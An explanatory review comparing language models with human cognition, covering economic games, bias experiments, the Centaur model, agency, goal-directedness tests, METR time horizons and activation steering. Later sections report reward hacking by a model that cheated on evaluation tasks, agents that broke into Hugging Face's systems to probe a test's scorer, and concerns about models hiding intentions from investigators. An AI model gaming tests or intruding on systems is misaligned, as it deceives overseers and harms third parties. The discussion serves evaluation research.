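Hou and colleagues found one case where two measurements of the same model disagreed. They asked models to rate their confidence in each answer and calculated how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50 per cent. People reached 71 per cent and the models only 57, which suggested that the models were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's ratings did, at 71 per cent for the 48 models where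 the researchers could calculate it. The models' stated confidence mostly failed to reflect the information in these probabilities.

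## Experiments on choice and reasoning

The tests so far mostly give each model a score. In an experiment, the researcher changes one condition, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answers move. People often refuse a gamble when the instructions describe its outcomes as gains and accept it when they describe the same outcomes as losses. A model whose choices move in the same way resembles people more closely than one that merely has the same average, because a fixed habit can match an average but doesn't respond to the change. (This assumes that the change doesn't also swap the labels on the options, as it did in one of the risk tasks that Meyer's group used.)

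### Sharing 100 dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $100 with another. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer suggested. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, but people often refuse low offers. In the dictator game, the second player has no say, so a selfish first player can keep everything.

A model that offers $50 may be following a fixed rule, such as "always offer half". It may recognise the game and apply a norm it learned from human writing, that an equal split is fair. Or it may weigh the two payoffs and prefer this outcome. All three give the same average offer, so researchers have to change the game to tell them apart.

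In *A Turing Test* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Mei, Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 play six such games. Each model played each role 30 times in separate sessions. Because the models were not paid, the researchers asked how they would play. The human data covered 108,314 people. Of these, 88,595 had played the games, mostly as college or high-school students, and the rest had filled in a Big Five questionnaire.

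GPT-4 offered exactly half every time, in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. People and GPT-3.5 offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game. GPT-4's constant offer suggests that it was following a rule or a norm, though a strong preference for equality would lead to the same offers. As the responder, GPT-4 most often said that it would accept $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would. That isn't necessarily inconsistent with its generous offers, because a player who wants to maximize the two players' total would also accept $1, since refusing destroys the whole $100.

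Mei and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the choices:

value of an outcome = *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

A purely selfish player has a *b* of 1, and a player who cares equally about both has a *b* of 0.5. The best fit was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. But in the dictator game, a *b* of 0.5 makes every split worth the same, because keeping $100 and keeping $50 both come to 50, so the formula can't explain why GPT-4 always chose half. A second version takes the square root of each payoff before weighting them, then squares the sum. With *b* at 0.5, an equal split is worth 50 and keeping everything is worth only 25. Mei and colleagues claim only that the models act as if they were maximising its value, though such a formula can be useful for forecasting.

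Changing the prompt affected GPT-4's answers more than the responder's veto had. When playing a mathematician, it accepted $1 in most cases, but as a legislator it usually demanded $50. A person asked to play those parts might change their answers too, so this mainly shows that GPT-4 can act a role. The trust game is more informative. One player invests money, the experimenter triples it, and a "banker" decides how much to return. When the possible investment was small, GPT-4 as the banker returned twice the amount invested, or $20 on a $10 investment. When it was larger, GPT-4 split the tripled sum evenly, which on a $10 investment would mean returning $15. Both are recognisable ideas of fairness, and switching between them looks more like picking a norm than applying one fixed preference.

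The "Turing test" in the title is statistical. The researchers drew one of the model's actions and one human action at random and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4 won this comparison more often than the human did in five of the eight game roles, and GPT-3.5 did so in two.

However, the test favours typical behaviour. In the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect, 45 per cent of people cooperated and 55 per cent defected. Judged on that round, a program that always defected would tie with a random person 55 per cent of the time and win the other 45 per cent. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that always playing the most common human action wins or ties. GPT-4 did badly in this game because it cooperated in 92 per cent of sessions. Tests based on conversation have a similar problem. In *Large language models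 pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges identified GPT-4.5 with an assigned persona as the human more often than they did real people, which shows how well it matched their expectations of a person.

### Newer models and classic biases

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) extended the games to five families of chatbots. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several ultimatum-game studies in which models generally refused low offers unless prompted to maximise their payoff. GPT-4's readiness to accept $1 may therefore be specific to that model or prompt.

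Experiments on biases in judgement provide more detailed evidence on newer models. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real people and asked the models to answer as those people in 16 classic experiments. They counted an effect as reproduced if it matched the one in the human sample. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16, two older DeepSeek models 7 each, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b 6 each, and Gemma-4-31B 5.

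In one experiment, models estimated how likely it was that a man was an engineer, given a short description of him and the number of engineers in his group. All of them correctly gave a lower probability when the group had 30 engineers than when it had 70, but three often repeated the stated proportion as their answer. People tend to rely on the description and give the proportion too little weight, so models and people can shift their answers in the same direction while arriving at them in quite different ways.

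Other effects disappeared or reversed. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario that tests whether they judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures, refusal rates ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 per cent. People tend to persist with something because they have already spent money on it, but every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash showed the opposite tendency.

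The anchoring experiment hardly tested the models. Researchers give people an arbitrary number before asking them to estimate how many African countries there are, and their estimates drift towards that number. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases, but a person who knew the answer wouldn't drift either. To test a model for anchoring, researchers would have to ask a question it can't reliably answer.

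### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained to behave like people in experiments. The group, led from the Helmholtz Center in Munich, wrote out 160 experiments as text, including the instructions, everything a participant saw and every choice the participant made. This collection, Psych-101, holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The group then took Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, left those parameters unchanged, and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, to predict the human choices.

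The researchers score each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. They average these scores over all choices, and a lower average is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. An average of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (*e* to the power of −0.44).

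The tests compared Centaur with ordinary Llama and with cognitive models, which are small mathematical theories psychologists had built for particular kinds of task. Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on data from the rest. Later tests used experiments that weren't in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
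| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment in the first test. Its lead of 0.56 on the slot-machine task overstates its advantage, because the researchers had fitted the cognitive model to a version with two options, and the model's settings transferred poorly to the version tested.

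In the version of the two-step task that Centaur trained on, a participant picks one of two spaceships and may find treasure on the planet it flies to. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare trips and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will pick the same ship again. Someone who understands the routes will pick the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based. Some people use one, some the other, and many mix them. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets, so it had learned more than the details of the spaceship story.

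In all these tests, Centaur's input included the person's real choices up to that point. Binz and colleagues consider it a stronger test to run the model alone, with its own earlier choices as input instead. When they did this on the two-step task, the simulated players showed the same spread of strategies as people. On another slot-machine task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored the less familiar option about as much as they did, which many language models don't do.

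### What the critics found

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur under conditions outside its training. It could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond. O'Grady (2025) reported the tests in *Science*, as quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). As in Hou and colleagues' digit-span tests, the digits remain in the model's input. But Binz and colleagues present Centaur as able to simulate people in any experiment that can be put into words, so it should forget digits as people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the *Nature* paper didn't put the model through severe tests, the kind a wrong theory would probably fail.

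Centaur also seems not to need instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which it did best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and when they replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. When they deleted everything except the sequence of letters people had chosen, it still beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

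The result with the false instruction is less damaging than it looks. Liu and Ding scored Centaur on how well it predicted real people, who had never seen that instruction and plainly weren't pressing J every time. A good forecaster should rely on the record of their choices and ignore the instruction. Ignoring it would be a failure only for a model that was supposed to act as a participant.

The bare sequence of letters is a bigger problem. Someone who repeats their last choice 80 per cent of the time is easy to predict without knowing the task. A program that uses only this habit scores −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.50, which is better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56 in the *Nature* paper. Those models used the same settings for everyone, so they couldn't adjust to one person's habits, whereas Centaur could detect them from earlier choices. This may explain some of Centaur's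 lead, but not all of it, because Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original text than in any of the three altered conditions. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions, but they don't reject the general approach.

The evidence conflicts on how closely Centaur matches people when it plays alone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) finds that Centaur predicts choices much better than it generates them on two learning tasks. In one task, the choices it had to predict came from a simple mathematical model of learning, not from people. The other used human choices from the same slot-machine task on which Binz and colleagues reported a close match. The study also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task from outside its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur kept to the old rule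 after it had stopped working, and dropped a rule that still worked, much more often than people did. A cognitive model built for the task also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

Binz's group has since answered part of this criticism. In a 2026 paper, they tested Centaur on more tasks that weren't in its training data, and it predicted people better there too, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports their claim that its training carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't address the digit span or the missing instructions.

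### What post-training changes

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a collection of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The paper compares ordinary base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models. The base models almost always predicted people's responses better.

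The gap, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. All three are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. If the scores followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen prediction from the base model beat one from the reasoning model about 54 per cent of the time. But the gap has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

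Overconfidence can't fully explain why post-trained models score worse than base models. It does worsen scores. If 60 per cent of people choose option A, a model that gives A a probability of 60 per cent scores 0.67, and one that gives it 90 per cent scores a much worse 0.98, although both rank A first. But overconfidence alone wouldn't change how often a model's first guess is right, and the post-trained models' first guesses were right less often. The gap was largest for language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that a base model has learned from human text, which would also fit the missing biases in Zhang and Ma's experiments.

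Similar effects appear in writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and post-trained models continue the same openings, and reports that post-training makes the text less like ordinary human writing.

Telling the model about the person it was simulating didn't help much. When the researchers added a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt, the effect on predictions of that person's choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts, but the posts didn't consistently help the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people would. Zhang and Ma got better results on such questionnaires when the prompt included the person's earlier answers to closely related questions,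 but the questions still related to the traits differently in the simulated people than in the real ones.

All the models in the Psych-201 comparison are open-weight, so the size of the effect in the proprietary assistants that most people use is unknown. The results still matter for the older studies of games, because those tested post-trained chatbots. GPT-4's exact equal split may reflect how OpenAI trained its assistant more than what a model learns from human text.

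### Word associations

In a word-association test, people see a word and say what comes to mind. Researchers can link each word to its associations to form a network, then compare the shape of whole networks as well as individual answers. Zhang and Ma used this method to compare people with three older models, Mistral-7b, Llama3.1-8b and Claude 3.5 Haiku, starting from words related to personality, stereotypes and morality.

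In all the networks, words formed tight clusters, but almost any word could be reached from any other in a few steps. The clusters in the models' networks also overlapped with the human ones more than chance would predict. The networks differed more in which words they contained. The models' networks and the human ones shared fewer than half of their words, and many words appeared only in the human answers. Human associations also better predicted how pleasant, arousing or concrete other people had rated a word.

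Many kinds of network have tight clusters and short paths, so this similarity is weak evidence about minds. The overlap between clusters is better evidence, but language models learn from text in which people put related words together, so the models could reproduce part of the structure without recalling words as people do. People recall words from experience as well as from language.

### Similar outputs and shared processes

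Most of these results show only that the models' outputs resemble people's. They include GPT-4's success in the statistical Turing test, its fair offers, the overlap in word associations, and Centaur's scores on new people in familiar experiments, since knowing someone's habits can be enough to predict what they will do.

The two-step task provides the best evidence that Centaur has learned more than a list of typical answers. Centaur's simulated players reacted to rare and common trips in the same variety of ways as people, and its predictions stayed accurate when the story changed. This suggests that Centaur has learned how people's choices depend on rewards and routes. But it learned this from records of people doing the same task, so it could be imitating the results of both strategies without using either. Such imitation would not be expected to extend to limits such as forgetting, and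 the digit test suggests that it doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanism.

Binz and colleagues agree that a theory is still missing, and their *Nature* paper shows how Centaur might help to find one. People chose between two products, each rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. When the researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices, its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule predicted the choices better than the original study's theories but not as well as Centaur. In all the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers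 then replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations, which made the rule about as accurate as Centaur (71.7 for the rule and 72.5 for Centaur, on a measure where lower is better).

The new rule is a claim about how people choose, and researchers could test it on products for which it and its rivals predict different choices. Centaur might make the same predictions by a different process, so the rule can't yet be taken as a description of how Centaur works.

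## Measuring agency and the pursuit of goals

Most of the experiments so far tested one choice at a time. Someone who gives an AI agent a week's work also wants to know whether it will keep pursuing what they asked for, and whether it might pursue something else. Both questions concern agency, which is harder to compare than ability because researchers disagree about what it is.

### What counts as an agent

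Computer scientists define agents broadly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) collect seven definitions from the field in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which seems to include a thermostat.

Philosophers usually require more of an agent. On the traditional view, an agent acts on beliefs and desires, as when someone reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes there is some in it. On a stricter view, the fullest kind of agency requires the ability to reflect on one's own desires, as when a person wonders why he eats when he is stressed. In the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) describes the tension between these two uses of the word. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship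 between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems work within objectives that somebody else programmed. A computer scientist could call a flight-booking program an agent and still agree with them about everything the program does.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) suggests describing agents on several dimensions instead of looking for one correct definition. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five dimensions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose four.

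| | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | What an observer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of goals | The system seeks certain states and returns to them after a disturbance | Goals range from one simple aim to many subgoals that need balancing | Whether it reaches the same result when circumstances change |
| Planning | Its decisions depend on one another over a long period | Part of goal complexity | Whether it gives up a small gain now for a larger one later |
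| Autonomy | It starts acting by itself and relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge | It acts without outside direction, on a scale with six levels | How often a person has to start, steer or correct it |
| Effect on the world | It changes things without anyone's help | The size of its effects, and how much its surroundings matter to people | What is different after it acts |
| Generality | Not included | It works across many tasks and domains | Whether it succeeds at different kinds of task |
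| Intention | It acts for reasons that it can reflect on | Not required | Whether it revises its reasons in the light of evidence |

Dung's idea of a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if assuming the goal helps people predict, understand or control what the system does. A chess program has goals in this sense, because its moves are easier to understand if we assume it is trying to capture the queen. Bacteria do too, since they reliably move away from harmful substances. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state.

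On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A video-game program that acts without waiting for a prompt has more autonomy than a chatbot, but if the chatbot is better at planning, neither has more agency overall.

The result also depends on how someone deploys the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that carries them out. Both could run on the same model, so an agency profile describes a model together with its tools and permissions.

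### What can be observed without settling whether there is a mind

Researchers can count how often a person steps in, or record what a system changes, without deciding whether the system has a mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly say that their dimensions don't require humanlike mental states. Dung's dimensions don't presuppose consciousness either, though Dung leaves open whether a being without it could score highly on all of them.

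It takes an experiment to tell whether a rat presses a lever for food out of habit or because it wants the food. Psychologists make the food unpleasant and then check whether the rat still presses. If it stops straight away, its behaviour depended on the value of the outcome. In a similar test, researchers might tell an AI agent that nobody needs one of the files it usually produces, and check whether it goes on producing it.

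Intention is the hardest dimension to observe. Dung requires a system to have beliefs, meaning information that it can combine with different aims and correct when evidence changes, and to be able to examine and reject its reasons. Researchers can test for these abilities, but passing the tests wouldn't persuade philosophers who think that acting for a reason also requires conscious experience. Dung adds that a deceptive system could make even its autonomy and effects hard to judge from its behaviour.

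### Whether models use the skills they have

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it is not disposed to use its ability fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) designed a test to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

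In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes. A single reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure each block several times and average the readings.

The researchers started by testing the component skill separately. They asked the model to find the height of one block and recorded its error. They then simulated, 10,000 times, a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. This predicts how well the model would do if it used its measuring skill fully. Finally, they compared the prediction with the towers the model actually built, using random choice as the zero point:

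goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

Suppose a tower of two blocks picked at random from a set of four averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest is 17 cm. Given its measuring errors, a model should be able to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67, so it achieved two-thirds of the improvement over chance that its skill allowed. A model that was less accurate at measuring, and so could be expected to average only 16.2 cm, would score 1 for building the same towers.

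Other tasks called for two towers of nearly equal height, which requires thinking through the possible arrangements. In some versions the model also had to build the towers while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most models didn't fully use their skills, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, though no block could be that tall.

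The researchers checked other explanations for the shortfall. Models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, so they led the Gemini models through the component tasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than on the full task, so length can't explain the whole shortfall. Their logs also showed that they nearly always understood how to approach the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it stayed well short of the prediction.

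The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, as one would expect if goal-directedness were a trait. The order was also similar on two measures that resemble persistence tests for people: how high a model built a tower that kept falling down, and how many times it measured a single block. Some Gemini models were exceptions on both. Testing eight models in one toy environment can't establish a trait, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence about current agents, most of which reason this way.

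The test measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may still have other goals. For example, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops after one measurement may be doing just that. People make similar trade-offs when they save energy on a dull job.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent may fail because it lacks ability. The researchers first tested an agent's abilities, then altered its environment. The agent coped when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal. But features that only looked like goals also affected its behaviour. An agent drawn to anything that looks like a goal could do well on ordinary tasks, so researchers need to include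 such decoys to find out what it is pursuing.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time skilled people need to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people who attempted the tasks earned extra pay for being fast or successful. METR took the geometric mean of the successful people's times, so if one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. The figure excludes people who gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. This probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the slowest people are the most likely to run out of time.

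METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve is a logistic one, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *t* is the time people need, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)<sup>*k*</sup> = 4 and *k* is about 0.585. For a one-hour task the odds are (289 / 60)<sup>0.585</sup>, or 2.51, so the chance of success is 2.51 / 3.51,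 or 71 per cent.

The same curve gives a 33 per cent chance of success on a 16-hour task, and it predicts 99 per cent success only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. A model with a headline figure of nearly five hours can therefore still be too unreliable to do a five-minute job unsupervised when mistakes would be serious.

A smooth curve can also hide uneven results. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The curve predicts 53 to 63 per cent for the shorter group. There were few tasks of either length, and METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) narrowed such intervals by increasing the number of tasks from 170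 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

### Scores at the edge of the test

The larger set of tasks soon became too easy to measure newer models precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the data can't show where it would start to fail.

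The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depends even more on a scoring decision. On some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used prohibited methods. METR (2026) calls this cheating and detected it more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
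| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts an attempt that cheated as a failure, which makes sense for someone who wants the work done as specified. But such an attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task properly, so this rule may understate the model's ability. Leaving these attempts out avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

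It is also unclear how far success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people who set the times were a small, biased sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score them, they rarely penalize mistakes, and none requires dealing with other agents. Lee adds that workers often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. Company projects differ from METR's tasks in many ways, so the gap doesn't show which difference matters.

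METR has since broadened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that models remained weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

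### Why a long horizon doesn't reveal a goal

A 12-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and a model may finish in a fraction of that. Even a model that did run for 12 hours would be pursuing a goal that came from the task. The horizon measures ability, and it can rise because a model knows more or makes fewer errors, without any change in what the model tends to pursue when nobody has given it a task.

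To show that a system has a persistent goal of its own, researchers would need evidence from situations that don't call for that goal. They could check whether the system pursues the same aim across unrelated tasks, after its instructions change, and at the expense of the work it was given. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests measuring coherence by how similar a system's goal is from one decision to the next, and notes that more intelligent systems aren't necessarily more coherent. It also argues that an agent has to persist to pursue a goal coherently. A model that keeps no record between tasks has little opportunity to do so.

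A model's success at writing a program gives no reason to attribute human motives to the model, such as wanting money, enjoying the problem or fearing a boss. A person who spends 12 hours on the same program may have any of these motives, and what she does when the pay stops will depend on which one she has.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is better evidence of its dispositions than its time horizon is. The cheating suggests that the model sometimes pursued a passing mark by means the task prohibited. But this tendency may depend on the situation, since METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

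### Inferring a motive from records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked. A more obvious guess would be that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

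The break-in fits both explanations. To choose between them, investigators need records of what the agents looked for and what they wrote while deciding what to do. These records are better evidence of an agent's immediate aim than of why it had that aim. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes efforts to get the scoring program to accept cheats, so understanding the program was probably a means to a better mark. An agent could act this way because training had rewarded high marks, without having anything like human curiosity or ambition.

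The records can also mislead. Noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An agent's written reasoning may leave out what caused its actions, just as people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, so one motive may not fit all of them.

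In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators says the group got a fairly good overall picture of how the agents reasoned about several important topics, including whether the agents knew their behaviour was unwanted. The investigators used AI systems to help read the records and had no strong reason to think these systems would sabotage the work. The same investigator expects such inquiries to get harder. METR says in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that if future models show far fewer signs of misconduct, this could mean either that they behave better or that they have learned to avoid detection.

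## Measurements taken inside the model

Some researchers measure the calculations that produce a model's words, instead of studying its questionnaire answers or written reasoning. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For every word or part of a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, each list contains 3,584 numbers.

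### Finding a direction for a trait

To look for warmth, researchers have a model write many replies as a warm character and many as a cold one, and record the activations. They average the activations for each group and subtract the cold average from the warm one. The difference is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

With only two dimensions, the arithmetic is short. If the warm replies average (4, 3) and the cold ones (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²), or 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1:

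*v* = (0.6, 0.8)

To find the projection of a new reply with activations (2, 1), researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in *v* and add the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The warm average has a projection of 4.8 and the cold average −0.2, so the new reply is a little less than halfway from cold to warm. A reply with activations (6, −2) also has a projection of 2.0, although its activations are far from the first reply's, because the projection doesn't measure differences at right angles to *v*.

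So far this is only a correlation. If the warm replies were also longer, the direction may partly track length. To test whether the direction affects warmth, researchers change the activations while the model is writing, a method called steering. Adding 2*v*, or (1.2, 1.6), moves the first reply to (3.2, 2.6) and raises its projection to 4.0. If adding the vector makes the model's replies warmer and subtracting it makes them colder, the direction influences warmth.

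Strong steering can put a model in a state that ordinary text never produces, and a direction that makes a model warm when added may not be what usually makes it warm. Removing the direction tests this better, because a model that relies on it should become less warm. Researchers also need to try random directions of the same size, since almost any large disturbance will change the output in some way.

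In *Persona vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to character traits. They contrasted replies that expressed a trait with neutral ones to obtain one direction per trait, and showed that steering the model along that direction changed its behaviour. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* that this and similar work covered only a handful of traits, picked case by case. They also found that when the prompt named only the trait, as in Chen's study, the model often held back from expressing unpleasant traits, so its replies differed little from the neutral ones.

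### The assistant character as a direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to the assistant character in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta play 275 roles, and recorded the average activations for each role. The roles differed most along a dimension from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, with the ordinary assistant close to the consultants' end. The roles fell in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

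The researchers then subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. When Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B was playing a debugger and someone asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When the researchers steered it along the axis, away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

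Lu and colleagues also tested whether position on the axis predicts behaviour. They measured a model's position during an opening exchange in some role, then asked it harmful questions, such as how to run a ransomware attack, using 2,750 openings and 440 questions in total. The further the model was from the assistant during the opening, the more often it gave a harmful answer. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. One reason the share wasn't higher is that the axis measures only distance from the assistant, not which role the model has taken on. A model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

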